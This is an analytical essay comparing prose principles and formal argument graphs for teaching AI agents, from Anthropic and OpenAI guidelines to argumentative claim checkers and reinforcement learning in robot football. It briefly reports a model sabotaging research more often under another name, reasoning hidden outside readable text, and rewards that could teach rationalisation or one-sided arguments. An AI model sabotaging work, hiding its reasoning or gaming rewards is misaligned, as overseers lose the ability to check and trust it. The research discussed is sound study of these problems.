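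The two accounts conflict less than they seem to. Kutasov and colleagues show that some training carries over to some distant tests, and that better explanations help it do so. They also say that their tests cannot rule out harmful behaviour elsewhere, and some of their results suggest that the effects of training can be narrow. Claude Sonnet 4 sabotaged research more often when the scenario gave the AI a name other than Claude. After training on the constitution, models gave different answers when asked what Claude believes and what they themselves believe. This gap, which persisted in Claude Opus 4.5, suggests that a model can learn a document well without fully taking it as a description of itself.

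Poor generalization would mean that the robot understands and can explain to a visitor why it should stay out of one infectious ward, but enters another because the door is a different colour. The robot avoids this failure if it consults a graph at every step, provided that the graph covers the new ward and the robot's sensors recognise the ward as infectious. It doesn't have this protection if the graph only supplied rewards during training.

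Lindsey also reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. Much of the appeal of plain text is that people can read it, but a written reason is less useful for checking an agent if the decisive thinking happens outside the text.

### Written principles at OpenAI

OpenAI relies on explained principles too. Its Model Spec publicly describes how it wants its models to behave. A revision on October 29, 2026 organised the document around five values: first faithfulness to what people intend, then minimizing harm, being honest and open, supporting people's own choices, and acting with care. The revision explains existing principles more clearly and drops most of the detailed rules about style, according to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026).

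The text includes reasons for rules that can conflict. Following instructions only literally fails people in cases they didn't foresee, but privately deciding what they "really" want takes their choices away. Under the Spec, the model should therefore raise considerations a person may have missed, such as the chance of regretting an angry email, but leave the decision to that person. This would be hard to encode as a graph because the right action depends on how likely regret is, how much an interruption would annoy the user, and whether the user has already thought about it.

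Even so, OpenAI's Spec has a chain of command that settles some conflicts between instructions by rank, rather than leaving them to the model's reading of prose. Root-level rules come only from the Spec itself, users can explicitly override user-level principles, and even an implied preference can override guidelines. This is close to a preference-based framework. The hospital could write a similar ranking, with the infection-control team above the ward staff and the ward staff above visitors, and settle most disputes at the door without a graph.

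Rank is less useful when the values conflict with each other. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a widely read newsletter on AI, points out that the five values often do. In *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, Mowshowitz (2026) objects that many of the new examples have overdetermined answers, meaning that more than one consideration already settles the case, so they don't teach the model what to do in hard cases. Suppose the hospital illustrates its emergency exception with a cardiac arrest in a ward that has no infectious patients, and with a robot that has just been disinfected. Every consideration favours going in, so the example doesn't show the robot what to do about a minor emergency in a ward full of transplant patients. Turning the case into a value-based framework would make the problem obvious, because the attack would succeed under every ranking.

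Claude's constitution puts more weight on character. Axios' *How Anthropic teaches Claude to be "good"* (2026) reports that the earlier version focused on explicit principles and guardrails rather than on judgement in the situation. Mowshowitz thinks the October revision widened the contrast with OpenAI's more rule-like approach. Both companies rely on prose, but only Anthropic has published numbers on how well this works. In *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values*, Constantin (2026) reports that OpenAI acknowledges its models "do not yet fully reflect" the Spec and is testing new training methods for teaching the values. Until OpenAI publishes the results, the revision is evidence of what the company believes about explained principles, but little evidence of how well they work.

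### Rewarding a model for arguing well

If reasons help a model behave, it seems natural to reward it for giving good ones. In *Consistency Is Not Validity* (October 2026), De Kuthy Meurers, Parisi and Bohnet of Google DeepMind tried this by training a small language model to argue about moral dilemmas, and tested whether its moral judgement improved.

The dilemmas came from four classic novels. A larger model extracted each one and translated it into logic as a situation P and two duties, D₁ and D₂. A solver then checked three conditions:

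- P and D₁ can hold together.
- P and D₂ can hold together.
- P, D₁ and D₂ cannot all hold together.

The robot stuck in the corridor with a blood sample fits the pattern, since it can obey either of its two bans but not both. The check removes dilemmas with an easy compromise that a model could exploit. Of 185 candidates, 156 passed. The researchers paired each of the 156 with five ethical outlooks, such as utilitarianism and Kantian ethics, which made 780 prompts.

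For each prompt the model wrote eight answers, all arguing from the assigned outlook. The same model then acted as judge. It compared every pair of answers for quality of argument, in both orders, which came to 56 judgements per prompt. If its preference changed when the answers swapped places, the comparison counted as a tie. A variant of the Bradley–Terry model that allows for ties turned the results into a strength s for each answer:

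P(answer i beats answer j) = exp sᵢ / (exp sᵢ + ν exp sⱼ)

Here ν is a number above 1 that allows for ties. With ν = 2, two equally strong answers would each win a third of the time and tie the rest. The training raised the probability of answers that, after a penalty for length, scored above the average of the other seven. It acted directly only on the visible answer, not on the model's preliminary thinking.

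The judge, an untrained model, was reasonable by the usual standard. In about two-thirds of 15,000 pairs of human-written arguments, it preferred the same argument in either order, and it agreed with human raters on 78.5 per cent of those pairs. Where people strongly preferred one argument, agreement rose to 93.3 per cent.

Training the model with a reward for good argument made its sentences shorter and increased its use of bullet points and bold type. The model also used words such as "must" and "should" much more often, and the reward favoured these words more than any other feature of style that the researchers tracked. It used fewer of the words people use to give reasons and make concessions, such as "because", "though" and "even if".

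The researchers then ran three tests on material unlike the training dilemmas: ambiguous moral choices, posts asking for advice about everyday conflicts, and fables with five possible morals. They also tried the untrained model with four hand-picked examples in its prompt.

| Measure | Untrained | Trained | Untrained, with four examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verdict changes when the options swap places | 14.3% | 6.6% | 2.1% |
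| Advice is indirect | 25.5% | 6.2% | 0.1% |
| Sides with whoever tells the story (moral sycophancy) | 45.3% | 44.0% | 26.8% |
| Accepts the user's framing of the problem | 5.2% | 7.5% | 29.0% |
| Picks the right moral for a fable | 56.5% | 53.4% | not tested |

The trained model gave firmer verdicts that depended less on the order of the options, but it was no better at resisting a one-sided story. When the researchers presented a conflict from one party's side and then from the other's, it still agreed with both narrators in 44 per cent of cases. It accepted the user's framing slightly more often, and its accuracy on the fables fell by three points. Four examples in the prompt made the untrained model more consistent than the trained one, but it then accepted the user's framing far more often.

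The reward explains much of this. The model practised defending whichever outlook the prompt assigned, and its judge rewarded answers that sounded as if they had settled the matter, regardless of whether the verdict was right or the premises were true. De Kuthy Meurers and colleagues suggest that a model rewarded for reaching verdicts will use the easiest premise available, the one the user has just supplied. They haven't tested that explanation, though it fits the results. They also warn that the method could teach a model to write persuasive rationalizations for a verdict chosen in advance.

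The experiment used only one model size and one training run per version, and no person evaluated the trained model's arguments. Two variations, one with invented dilemmas and one that also trained the preliminary thinking, produced the same split between consistency and judgement. The model judged itself in every run, so a stronger, separate judge might give different results.

The DeepMind study is evidence against rewarding a model for how its arguments read. It is much weaker evidence against teaching with plain text, because the Anthropic and DeepMind experiments used text so differently. At Anthropic, Kutasov and colleagues trained a model on answers revised to fit principles that people had written. The DeepMind model had no such principles to follow and relied on its own judgment of which answer was better argued.

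The result does not favour graphs either, because the researchers never trained a model on an argument graph. Their solver confirmed that each pair of duties conflicted, but its encoding could not express that one duty outweighs the other, so the judge chose between them. A graph would show each dilemma as two arguments attacking each other, and its grounded extension would be empty until someone supplied a ranking. The researchers suggest using weighted constraints to include such rankings in future, but someone would still have to choose the weights.

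A graph would have scored perfectly on the measure that improved most, because its arguments have no order and swapping two of them cannot change which ones the semantics accepts. But this study shows that this kind of consistency guarantees little. Suppose a user describes a quarrel with a colleague and leaves out the colleague's side. If the graph contains only the user's arguments, nothing attacks them, and grounded semantics accepts them all. The graph might make the omission easier to notice than a fluent paragraph would, but the DeepMind experiment did not test that.

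## The case for letting language models write the graph

In the combined view, a language model turns people's words into arguments, links and base scores, and a fixed formal semantics computes the verdict. In the hospital, the nurse would say that emergencies are an exception. The model would add her argument and its attack on the ban, and the solver would recompute the verdict. Nobody would have to encode anything by hand, and the model would no longer determine which reason wins.

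A model can extract arguments from what people have written or generate new ones from its own knowledge, and Vasileiou and colleagues treat these as separate tasks. An agent that learns from its trainers' reasons needs extraction, so it depends on how accurately a model can convert people's text into a graph. The best-known systems generate their arguments instead, so their results are only indirect evidence of how well a model would handle trainers' reasons.

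### From a claim to an answer

Freedman, Dejl and colleagues (2024), in *Argumentative Large Language Models for Explainable and Contestable Claim Verification*, built the system that much of the later work starts from. It judges whether a claim is true or false, in three steps:

1. A language model writes one short argument for the claim and one against it, or declines if it finds no convincing argument. A larger version repeats this for each of the two arguments, which gives a tree of seven arguments including the claim.
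2. In a separate prompt, the model rates how compelling each argument is, from 0 to 100 per cent. These ratings become the base scores. The claim itself starts either at a neutral 0.5 or at the model's own confidence that it is true.
3. The DF-QuAD semantics computes the claim's final strength. Anything above 0.5 counts as true.

DF-QuAD first combines all the attackers of an argument into one number. If their strengths are v₁ to vₙ, the combined strength is

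x = 1 − (1 − v₁)(1 − v₂) … (1 − vₙ)

or 0 if there are none. The supporters combine into y in the same way, and the formula for one attacker and one supporter then applies to x and y.

A claim with a base score of 0.5, a supporter at 0.8 and an attacker at 0.6 ends at 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.6. Adding a second attacker with a strength of 0.5 raises the attackers' combined strength to 1 − 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.8. That equals the supporter's strength, so the claim returns to 0.5.

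The paper's opening example is the claim that Kepler's works were once banned in Spain. Direct and step-by-step prompting both gave the answer "false". In the argumentative version, the model Mixtral supported the claim with the argument that Kepler's works were once controversial, and rated this 0.85. It attacked the claim with the argument that it had no access to precise historical records, and rated that 0.70. Neither argument has much to do with Spain. The claim's final score was 0.75, so the system answered "true". But the formula only gives 0.75 if the claim started at about 0.71, so the two arguments added about 0.04 to the model's initial confidence.

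### Contesting an argument

Suppose the claim is "the robot may enter the ward". The emergency supports it at 0.8 and the risk of infection attacks it at 0.6, so the claim's strength is 0.6 and the robot may go in. The nurse thinks the model has underrated the risk and raises the attack to 0.9. The claim's strength falls to 0.5 − 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.45, and the robot stays out. Anyone reviewing the decision later can see which number she changed. If she had typed her objection into an ordinary chat, the model might or might not have taken it into account.

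Freedman and colleagues show the same thing with a claim that their system wrongly judged false. The argument against it had a score of 0.9 but rested on a fallacy. Lowering the score to 0.5 changed the verdict to "true".

They also prove that such changes never push the claim the wrong way. Call an argument "pro" if the path from it to the claim contains an even number of attacks, and "con" if the number is odd. The doctor's report that the emergency is over is pro the ban on entering, because it attacks the ban's attacker. Under DF-QuAD:

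- Raising the base score of a pro argument never weakens the claim, and raising that of a con argument never strengthens it.
- Adding a pro argument never weakens the claim, and adding a con argument never strengthens it.

Both results assume that the rest of the graph stays the same and that the graph is a tree, with exactly one path from each argument to the claim. The tree assumption excludes any argument that affects the claim in two ways, such as an alarm that signals an emergency but also warns of contamination.

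A change can also have no effect. If one attacker already has a strength of 1, the attackers' combined strength stays at 1 however many more people add. The paper's introduction says that changing the graph will measurably affect the output, but the proof for DF-QuAD is weaker. The quadratic energy semantics, which Civit and colleagues use for their robot, satisfies a strict version, in which every such change alters the claim's strength unless it is already 0 or 1. Freedman and colleagues found it slightly less accurate than DF-QuAD.

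None of this makes the new verdict more likely to be right. The system will follow the nurse just as reliably if she is wrong about the infection risk.

### What the arguments add to accuracy

Freedman and colleagues tested their system on claims about common misconceptions (TruthfulClaim), general-knowledge claims that take several steps to check (StrategyClaim) and medical exam questions (MedClaim). Each set had 500 claims, half of them true. The models date from 2024 or earlier and are long out of date, so the scores matter mainly as a comparison between methods. These are the results for GPT-4o mini:

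| Method | TruthfulClaim | StrategyClaim | MedClaim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct question | 78% | 77% | 74% |
| Step-by-step reasoning | 79% | 75% | 72% |
| Model's confidence in the claim, no arguments | 79% | 74% | 71% |
| Two arguments, claim starts at 0.5 | 74% | 66% | 62% |
| Two arguments, claim starts at the model's confidence | 81% | 74% | 71% |

The researchers tried seven models on all three sets and an eighth on MedClaim, for a total of 22 comparisons. With two arguments and a neutral starting score, the system did worse than step-by-step reasoning in all 22. When it started from the model's own confidence, it did better in 4, tied in 1 and did worse in 17, mostly by a few points. The researchers call this comparable performance with the added benefit of a faithful explanation, which is a fair description of the version that starts from the model's confidence.

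But the third row of the table is the more telling comparison, because it uses only the model's confidence in the claim, with no arguments. Adding two arguments to that score improved accuracy by only about 0.3 percentage points on average over the 22 comparisons. So when the system gets an answer right, the graph usually isn't the reason. The explanation is still faithful to the calculation, but the most important number in it is the confidence score, which the model gave without any argument.

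Newer models have not removed the problem. *Incorporating argumentation frameworks for LLM decision-making* (Han, Xiong and Ma, 2026) used the method with DeepSeek-V4-Flash to predict outcomes in six collections of debates and discussions, such as which side won a debate or what Wikipedia's editors decided to do with an article. The argumentative method got about 65 per cent right, while simply asking the model got 74.4 per cent right.

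Han and colleagues then had the model write each argument from the position of someone who spoke in the debate, using that person's own statements. This is closer to what a trainer's reasons would require, and it reached 78.4 per cent. That result doesn't come only from the speakers' arguments, because the claim's starting score comes from a separate model built to give probabilities for fixed answers. That model reached 77 per cent by itself, so the graph added 1.4 points.

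### ARGORA

*ARGORA* (Jin, Kim and colleagues, 2026) uses a graph to choose between competing answers. Three "experts", copies of one language model with different instructions, each answer a question. They then give reasons for and against each answer, criticise one another's reasons, and reply to the criticisms. The system discards near-duplicates and builds one tree per distinct answer. Another copy of the model, the orchestrator, marks every argument for relevance, evidence and logic, and the average of the three marks is the argument's base score. The semantics computes a strength for each answer, and the system chooses the strongest.

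The system finds out which arguments mattered by deleting one link at a time and recalculating. In the example with a supporter at 0.8 and an attacker at 0.6, deleting the supporter's link lowers the claim from 0.6 to 0.2, and deleting the attacker's raises it to 0.9. If a deletion changes which answer wins, the decision depended on that link. This is a better explanation than a transcript of the discussion because anyone can repeat the calculation.

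Jin and colleagues also measured what the graph contributed by comparing the answer that had the highest base score with the answer that won after the supporting and attacking arguments were counted. The table gives the results for GPT-4o mini with DF-QuAD. The majority vote uses three separate answers from the same model, prompted to reason in a similar way.

| Benchmark | Majority vote | ARGORA | Wrong answers fixed | Right answers spoiled |
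|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Pro (many subjects) | 61.8% | 63.8% | 20 | 11 |
| MedQA (medicine) | 81.2% | 81.2% | 14 | 5 |
| TruthfulQA (misconceptions) | 82.4% | 88.2% | 8 | 4 |
| GPQA Diamond (graduate science) | 45.9% | 45.0% | 12 | 10 |
| Murder mysteries | 63.2% | 66.4% | 14 | 7 |
| Object placement | 51.1% | 52.3% | 7 | 11 |
| Team allocation | 53.2% | 56.4% | 9 | 8 |

Across 2,454 questions, the graph corrected 84 answers and spoiled 56, an encouraging but small net gain of just over one percentage point. Only the MedQA result is statistically significant at the 5 per cent level, and there ARGORA only tied with the majority vote. On TruthfulQA, where ARGORA appears most successful, it led by almost six points, but the graph accounts for less than one of them. The rest came from the experts' answers and the orchestrator's marks.

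The graph did not help with object placement or team allocation. Both tasks involve tracking many details in a long story, and the researchers suggest that splitting the work between experts may lose some of those details.

Jin and colleagues repeated five of the tests with a stronger model, GPT-5 mini, and five experts. On team allocation, the graph now fixed 17 answers and spoiled only 3, which is the clearest result in the paper. They think a model has to be capable enough before its disagreements become informative. That doesn't explain why the graph became harmful on graduate science, where it fixed 9 answers and spoiled 14. Even on team allocation, a majority vote of five answers did slightly better than ARGORA, at 79.6 per cent against 78.0.

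The choice of semantics also changed the outcome. On graduate science with GPT-4o mini, replacing DF-QuAD with quadratic energy raised the number of wrong answers fixed from 12 to 15 and cut the number of right answers spoiled from 10 to 6, with the same arguments, links and base scores. On object placement, changing the semantics turned a net loss into a tie. Jin and colleagues used the correct answers to pick the best semantics for each benchmark, so these figures are an upper limit. A hospital would have to choose without knowing which semantics works best for its disputes, and two hospitals that chose differently could reach opposite decisions from the same graph.

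### An open calculation with opaque inputs

It is much harder to explain why the model rated the emergency 0.8 than to check that 0.8 and 0.6 lead to 0.6. Jin and colleagues found that models tend to give extreme scores of 0 or 1, and often rate arguments between 0.8 and 1 whatever their quality. They therefore told the model to treat 0.5 as normal and to expect most scores to fall between 0.3 and 0.7. This makes the scores more useful, but their spread now depends partly on the instruction.

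Inflated scores can leave the graph with almost no effect on a claim's strength. Three supporters at 0.8 have a combined strength of 0.992, and three attackers at 0.9 have 0.999. A claim that started at 0.5 therefore ends at 0.4965, even though the attackers were clearly stronger.

The links can also be wrong. Freedman and colleagues' system labels an argument as an attack because the prompt asked for one, even if the argument doesn't attack the claim. In the Kepler example, the missing historical records are a reason to be unsure whether Spain banned the books, but hardly a reason to think it never did. Missing arguments are even harder to notice. Jin and colleagues acknowledge that debate offers no guarantee when all the experts share a false belief. If none of the experts knows that the transplant patients have moved to another floor, the graph will look complete without that fact.

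Some systems respond by letting a model make the final decision. In an optional step of ARGORA, a model reads the answers and a summary of the discussion, but not the graph's scores, and judges which answer is best. If it prefers another answer with enough confidence, the system looks for a single link whose deletion would make that answer win. This step changed accuracy by less than one percentage point with DF-QuAD. It also weakens the explanation, because the system removes the link to change the winner, without anyone having found a fault in the argument. A second method from Han and colleagues, which checks facts against retrieved documents, uses the grounded extension only to show a model which pieces of evidence survived, and the model then decides. A version of this method beat answering directly from the documents in all six settings they tried. But the model can ignore the grounded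 extension, so the graph no longer determines the answer.

Advocates of the combined view can reply that it at least lets people find the errors. The graph showed the fallacious argument with its score of 0.9, and someone could correct it without retraining anything. *ArgLLM-App* (2026) provides an interface where users can inspect the graph and add their own arguments. The case study by Dejl and colleagues suggests that a correction can also help with later cases.

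There is some evidence that reviewing a graph catches mistakes. *CAF-Gen* (2026) describes a system in which one agent builds a detailed argument graph from a text and another reviews it, sending it back until the errors are fixed. The share of graphs that passed rose from 34.6 to 91.3 per cent, which means that about two-thirds of the first attempts had faults serious enough to reject. But the reviewer was software, so the result doesn't show that a nurse with a minute to spare would spot the same faults or know whether 0.8 was too high. Freedman and colleagues left tests with people to future work, as did Jin and colleagues. For now, the claim that people can correct these graphs rests on proofs about what happens after a correction and on examples that the researchers chose.

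### From answering questions to training

Most of these systems judge claims, answer multiple-choice exam questions or predict who won a debate. None of these tasks involves an agent that learns how to act. Dejl and colleagues come a little closer to that by putting a possible decision, such as a treatment, at the root of each tree. A robot's possible actions, such as "enter" and "wait", could be roots in the same way.

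Freedman, Dejl and colleagues (2026) extend the method to training in *Neurosymbolic Learning for Inference-Time Argumentation*, although they still train a claim checker. It answers "true" if the claim's strength is high, "false" if it is low and "uncertain" if it is in between. The claim always starts at a strength of 0.5, so the model's own confidence can't affect the answer in the way it did in the 2024 system.

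They first train the model that assigns base scores. Because DF-QuAD is differentiable, training can trace an error in the claim's final strength back to each argument's score. Suppose the claim is true, so its target strength is 1, but its current strength is 0.6, with a supporter at 0.8 and an attacker at 0.6. Raising the supporter's score by 0.1 would add 0.05 to the claim's strength, and so would lowering the attacker's by 0.1. Training adjusts the scoring model to do both. Optional loss terms push the model to give similar scores to paraphrases of the same argument and to respect a given ranking.

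The part that writes the arguments then learns by reinforcement. For each claim it writes several sets of arguments, and the semantics turns each set into a strength v. If the claim is true and β is the threshold for answering "true", the reward is

100 if v ≥ β, and 200v/β − 100 otherwise.

When β is 0.75, a strength of 0.6 scores 60 points. The formulas for false and uncertain claims are similar. On two datasets, the trained system beat earlier argumentative methods and was competitive with direct prompting. It computed every verdict from arguments that people can inspect.

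Of the work on the combined view, this comes closest to using a graph's verdict as a training signal, but the reward depends only on the claim's final strength and its label. For a true claim, the model can earn the reward by finding good supporting arguments or by writing weak objections, and a sound objection can lower the reward. The verdict would still follow from the arguments, so the explanation would remain faithful in the narrow sense, but a reader would see a more one-sided debate than the evidence justifies. De Kuthy Meurers and colleagues raised a similar worry about rewarding persuasive prose.

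Another option is to train the model to do the solver's job. *ArgGYM* (2026) generates problems in formal argumentation and uses a program to check the answers. Rewarding a small model, Qwen3.5-4B, for correct answers more than doubled the share of tasks it solved completely. The improvement carried over to problems in ordinary language if they stated their rules, exceptions and priorities explicitly. In another test, the model almost never revised an earlier conclusion when new evidence called for it, either before or after training. The model also failed to learn some skills because it too rarely succeeded at them by chance. On one type of problem about preferences between premises, it earned a reward in only 1 of 2,480 attempts.

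The failure to revise matters for the ward, where the doctor's message should reverse what the nurse's message allowed. A solver revises the verdict automatically once the new argument is in the graph. The evidence comes from one small model and a single training run, but it suggests that it is safer to have the model write the graph and the solver compute the verdict.

So far, agents that act have used graphs from sources other than language models. Civit and colleagues' robot consults a graph while it works, and they chose quadratic energy partly because it tends to settle quickly when the graph has loops. Two older projects used argumentation to provide rewards in a simulated game and a maze, but Freedman and colleagues (2026) point out that neither generates its own arguments. None of these projects uses a language model to turn a trainer's remarks into a graph and then trains an acting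 agent on the graph's verdicts.

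## Whether expert advice written as arguments speeds up learning

Agents have already learned from the conclusions of argument graphs, but people wrote those graphs by hand. The main example is argumentation accelerated reinforcement learning, which Gao and Toni tested on simulated football players in 2014. Their learning algorithm predates the spread of deep neural networks in this field, so the results don't show what current agents can do. They are still the most direct evidence on whether advice written as arguments helps an agent learn.

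The game, Takeaway, comes from the robot football competition RoboCup. A team of keepers follows a fixed strategy to pass the ball around a small field. The learners are the takers, who try to get the ball. Each taker repeatedly chooses between tackling the keeper who has the ball and marking another keeper, which means blocking a pass to that keeper. There is always one more keeper than takers. An episode ends when a taker gets the ball or the ball leaves the field, so better takers tend to have shorter episodes.

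### From advice to a graph

Each piece of advice has the form "do this action if this condition holds". Gao and Toni wrote five kinds, and each promotes its own value:

- Tackle if you are the taker closest to the ball. This stops the keepers from holding on to it.
- Mark a keeper if, seen from the ball, you are at the smallest angle to that keeper. This helps to intercept a pass.
- Mark a keeper if you are the closest taker to that keeper. This helps to tackle soon after a pass.
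- Mark a keeper who is open, meaning that no taker is within 15 degrees of the line of the pass.
- Mark a keeper who is far away, at least 10 units from every taker.

At any moment, the graph contains only the arguments whose conditions hold. Two arguments attack each other if they recommend different actions to the same taker, because a player can do only one thing at a time. They also attack each other if they recommend the same action to different takers, because having two players mark one keeper is wasteful.

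An expert must also rank the values. Gao and Toni rank tackling first, then angle and closeness equally, then open keepers, then distant keepers. As in any value-based framework, an attack fails if its target promotes a higher-ranked value than the attacker does. The grounded extension of the graph, once failed attacks are removed, is the advice for that moment.

In the paper's example there are two takers and three keepers, and keeper 1 has the ball. Five arguments apply:

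| Argument | Advice | Condition that holds |
|---|---|---|
| V | Taker 1 should tackle | Closest to the ball |
| W | Taker 1 should mark keeper 2 | Smallest angle |
| X | Taker 1 should mark keeper 2 | Closest to keeper 2 |
| Y | Taker 1 should mark keeper 3 | Smallest angle |
| Z | Taker 2 should mark keeper 3 | Closest to keeper 3 |

V conflicts with W, X and Y because taker 1 cannot tackle and mark at once. Y conflicts with W and X for the same reason, and with Z because both takers would mark keeper 3. Each conflict is a mutual attack, so every argument has an attacker and the grounded extension is empty.

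The ranking puts V above W, X and Y, so their attacks on V fail. The other attacks still succeed in both directions, because angle and closeness rank equally. The calculation is now:

F(∅) = {V}
F({V}) = {V, Z}
F({V, Z}) = {V, Z}

Taker 1 should tackle, and since that keeps taker 1 from marking keeper 3, taker 2 should mark keeper 3. V defeats Y, the only argument against Z, just as the doctor's report in the ward defeated the only argument against the ban.

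### From the graph to a bonus

The takers don't have to follow this advice. It only gives them a bonus, through a variant of potential-based shaping called look-back advice. The potential Φ(s, a) is 2 if an accepted argument recommends action a to the taker in state s, and 0 otherwise. After each new choice of action, the taker receives

Φ(sₜ, aₜ) − γ⁻¹Φ(sₜ₋₁, aₜ₋₁)

on top of the game's own reward. Leaving discounting aside, a taker gains 2 points when it starts to follow the advice, nothing more while it continues, and loses the 2 points when it stops. The bonuses for a whole episode therefore add up to 2 or 0, depending only on whether the last action followed the advice. The game itself deducts a point at every step until the last, which earns 10. Takers choose an action every half second, so an episode that lasts ten seconds longer costs about 20 points more. The bonus influences which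 actions a taker tries early on, but it is too small to compensate for a bad strategy.

### What the theorems guarantee

Gao and Toni prove that the grounded extension never recommends two different actions to one taker or the same action to two takers. Two arguments that broke either rule would attack each other. The ranking can cancel one direction of a mutual attack but never both, so one argument would still attack the other, and an extension cannot contain both arguments in that case. The advice is therefore guaranteed to be coordinated, although the takers can still ignore it.

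A third theorem, that any advice a taker receives promotes the highest value among that taker's applicable arguments, does not hold in general. Suppose taker 1 has a strong argument for marking keeper 3 and a weak one for marking keeper 2, but taker 2 has an even stronger argument for marking keeper 3. Taker 2's argument defeats taker 1's strong one and so reinstates the weak one. Advising taker 1 to mark keeper 2 is sensible, since the team then covers both keepers, but it doesn't promote taker 1's highest value. The proof omits the case where a teammate's argument defeats the taker's own.

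The graph also stays small. A team of N agents with M actions each has M^N joint actions (combinations of one action per agent), but the number of arguments grows only in proportion to M × N if each action has a fixed number of possible reasons. Three takers with four actions each have 64 joint actions and 12 taker-action pairs. Ten takers with eleven actions each have about 26 billion joint actions but only 110 pairs.

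Avoiding a search over joint actions is an advantage over methods that need one, but it doesn't explain any gain over the standard learners in the football tests, because each of those also chose only its own action. Unlike standard learning, the graph requires each taker to observe or receive its teammates' applicable arguments.

### The football tests

Gao and Toni ran games with two and three learning takers and averaged the results over 30 independent runs, each with up to 40 hours of learning. The standard learners used SARSA, a close relative of Q-learning, and the advised learners used SARSA with the bonus added. A third team didn't learn. Its takers always followed the advice, and tackled if they had none.

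In both games, the advised learners won the ball sooner than the standard learners throughout training, and their results varied less between runs. The paper shows this only as curves, on scales of 9 to 16 seconds per episode with two takers and 6 to 13 with three, so the gain was roughly a few seconds at most. The advised learners also did much better than the team that always followed the advice.

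The comparison with earlier bonuses is weaker. In *Multi-Agent, Reward Shaping for RoboCup KeepAway*, Devlin, Grześ and Kudenko (2011) rewarded takers for spreading out, for keeping to roles as tacklers or markers, or for both. A longer paper, *An Empirical Study of Potential-Based Reward Shaping and Advice*, covers the same three schemes. According to Gao and Toni, these schemes helped teams of three takers but misled teams of two on a field of the same size, and even the successful ones improved less on standard learning than the argument-based bonus did. But Gao and Toni compared their results with published plots from an older version of the simulator, in which players had less information about their own position. The advice also differed in content, so the comparison can't separate the benefit of the argument graph from the benefit of better football advice.

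### Would a priority list do as well?

Someone with the same advice and ranking could use a priority list instead of the graph. They would go through the applicable advice from highest rank to lowest and accept each item unless it conflicts with one already accepted. In the example, they would accept V, skip W, X and Y, and accept Z.

Gao and Toni didn't test such a list, but it must agree with the grounded extension whenever no two conflicting arguments tie. The higher argument in each conflict then defeats the lower one, so an argument survives exactly when it conflicts with no surviving argument above it, which is the same test the list applies. The first two theorems also hold for the list, because it never accepts two conflicting items. In a game like this, the useful part is deciding what counts as a conflict and which advice matters most, and the semantics adds little after that. It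 could add more where attacks run in one direction, as when an exception undercuts a rule.

The two methods can differ when arguments tie, because a list has to break the tie somehow, whereas grounded semantics may accept neither side. Gao and Toni, in *Argumentation-Based Reinforcement Learning for RoboCup Soccer Takeaway*, give a second scene in which this matters. Taker 1 should again tackle. Taker 2 has one argument from angle and one from closeness for marking keeper 2, and another from closeness for marking keeper 3. They rank angle and closeness equally, so the arguments for the two keepers defeat each other and taker 2 should get no advice. Gao and Toni nevertheless report that taker 2 should mark keeper 2, which follows only if angle ranks above closeness.

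If the whole extension is empty, no action earns a bonus and the method becomes standard reinforcement learning. This is a safe default, but the football tests could hardly have triggered it. Unless two takers are equally far from the ball, exactly one taker always has an argument for tackling. That argument promotes the top value, so nothing defeats it. The tests therefore don't measure how the method performs when experts' advice cancels out completely.

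### Who supplies the ranking

In these tests the researchers wrote and ranked the advice. All takers shared one ranking that stayed fixed throughout the game. Gao's doctoral thesis, *Argumentation accelerated reinforcement learning* (2014), extended the method to other tasks, including a game in which students supplied the arguments. Gao concluded that people with little background in argumentation or reinforcement learning could use the method easily.

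Experts who agree on the advice may still rank it differently. Suppose a second coach ranks tackling below angle and closeness. In the two-taker example, W, X and Y would then defeat V, and the remaining ties would leave every argument with an attacker, so this coach's grounded extension would be empty. *A Contractualist Argumentation Framework for Moral Decision-Making* (2026) proposes computing a grounded extension for each person and keeping only the arguments that appear in all of them. No arguments would remain for these two coaches, so the takers would get no bonus, even though the first coach had clear advice for both of them.

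*ORLA* (Otero, Craandijk and Bex, 2023) keeps the five kinds of advice and the attack rules but uses reinforcement learning, rather than an expert, to find the ranking. A neural network orders the arguments one at a time, starting with the strongest. The takers then play a match in which the resulting graph determines their actions, and a shorter match earns a higher reward. Over many matches, the network learns which orders lead to shorter matches.

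There are 39 possible arguments with three takers and four keepers. One version of the method ranks each argument separately, without ties, which makes it equivalent to a learned priority list. Another version averages those ranks to rank the five values. The researchers trained their players on a 40 by 40 field and tested every strategy over 1,000 matches on each of three field sizes. The table gives the average match length in seconds, so lower is better.

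| Strategy | 30 × 30 | 40 × 40 | 60 × 60 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Older hand-written rules | 8.16 | 13.32 | 14.83 |
| Graph with the expert ranking | 7.06 | 9.68 | 13.27 |
| Standard reinforcement learning | 7.28 | 9.14 | 14.99 |
| Graph extracted from the standard learner | 8.02 | 12.16 | 19.96 |
| Graph with 39 separately ranked arguments | 7.13 | 9.23 | 13.71 |
| Graph with a learned ranking of five values | 7.19 | 8.67 | 13.29 |

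On the training field, the learned ranking of values beat the expert ranking by about 10 per cent and standard learning by about 5 per cent. It differed from the expert ranking only in placing angle above closeness, which the expert had tied. That probably helped because ties can leave a taker without advice, as in the second scene, although Otero and colleagues didn't test this explanation. On the other two fields, the expert ranking did as well as the learned one. Standard learning did worse than both on the largest field, which suggests that the experts' advice carried over to new conditions better than behaviour learned on one field.

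In this system the graph is the policy, whereas Gao and Toni's graph only influences training. The graph extracted from the standard learner imitates a finished policy. It chose the same action as that policy 99 per cent of the time for one taker and 97 per cent for another, but only 41 per cent for the third.

These results measure how well the finished players performed, so they don't show that the takers learned faster. The study also doesn't compare its method with Gao and Toni's bonus. Because the graph is the policy, the players can learn to prefer one argument over another, but they can't discover a useful move that no argument recommends.

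### How learners overcome bad advice

A bonus leaves the agent free to act against the advice. Suppose an expert tells the closest taker to tackle, but in some positions this opens up an easy pass. The bonus makes tackling look attractive at first, but the taker still occasionally tries other actions at random. When marking ends episodes sooner, the game's reward raises the taker's estimate of marking's value. Methods that turn advice into hard limits don't allow this correction, because the agent never tries what the advice rules out. However, a bonus is unsuitable for a norm that the agent must not break, because the agent can still break it.

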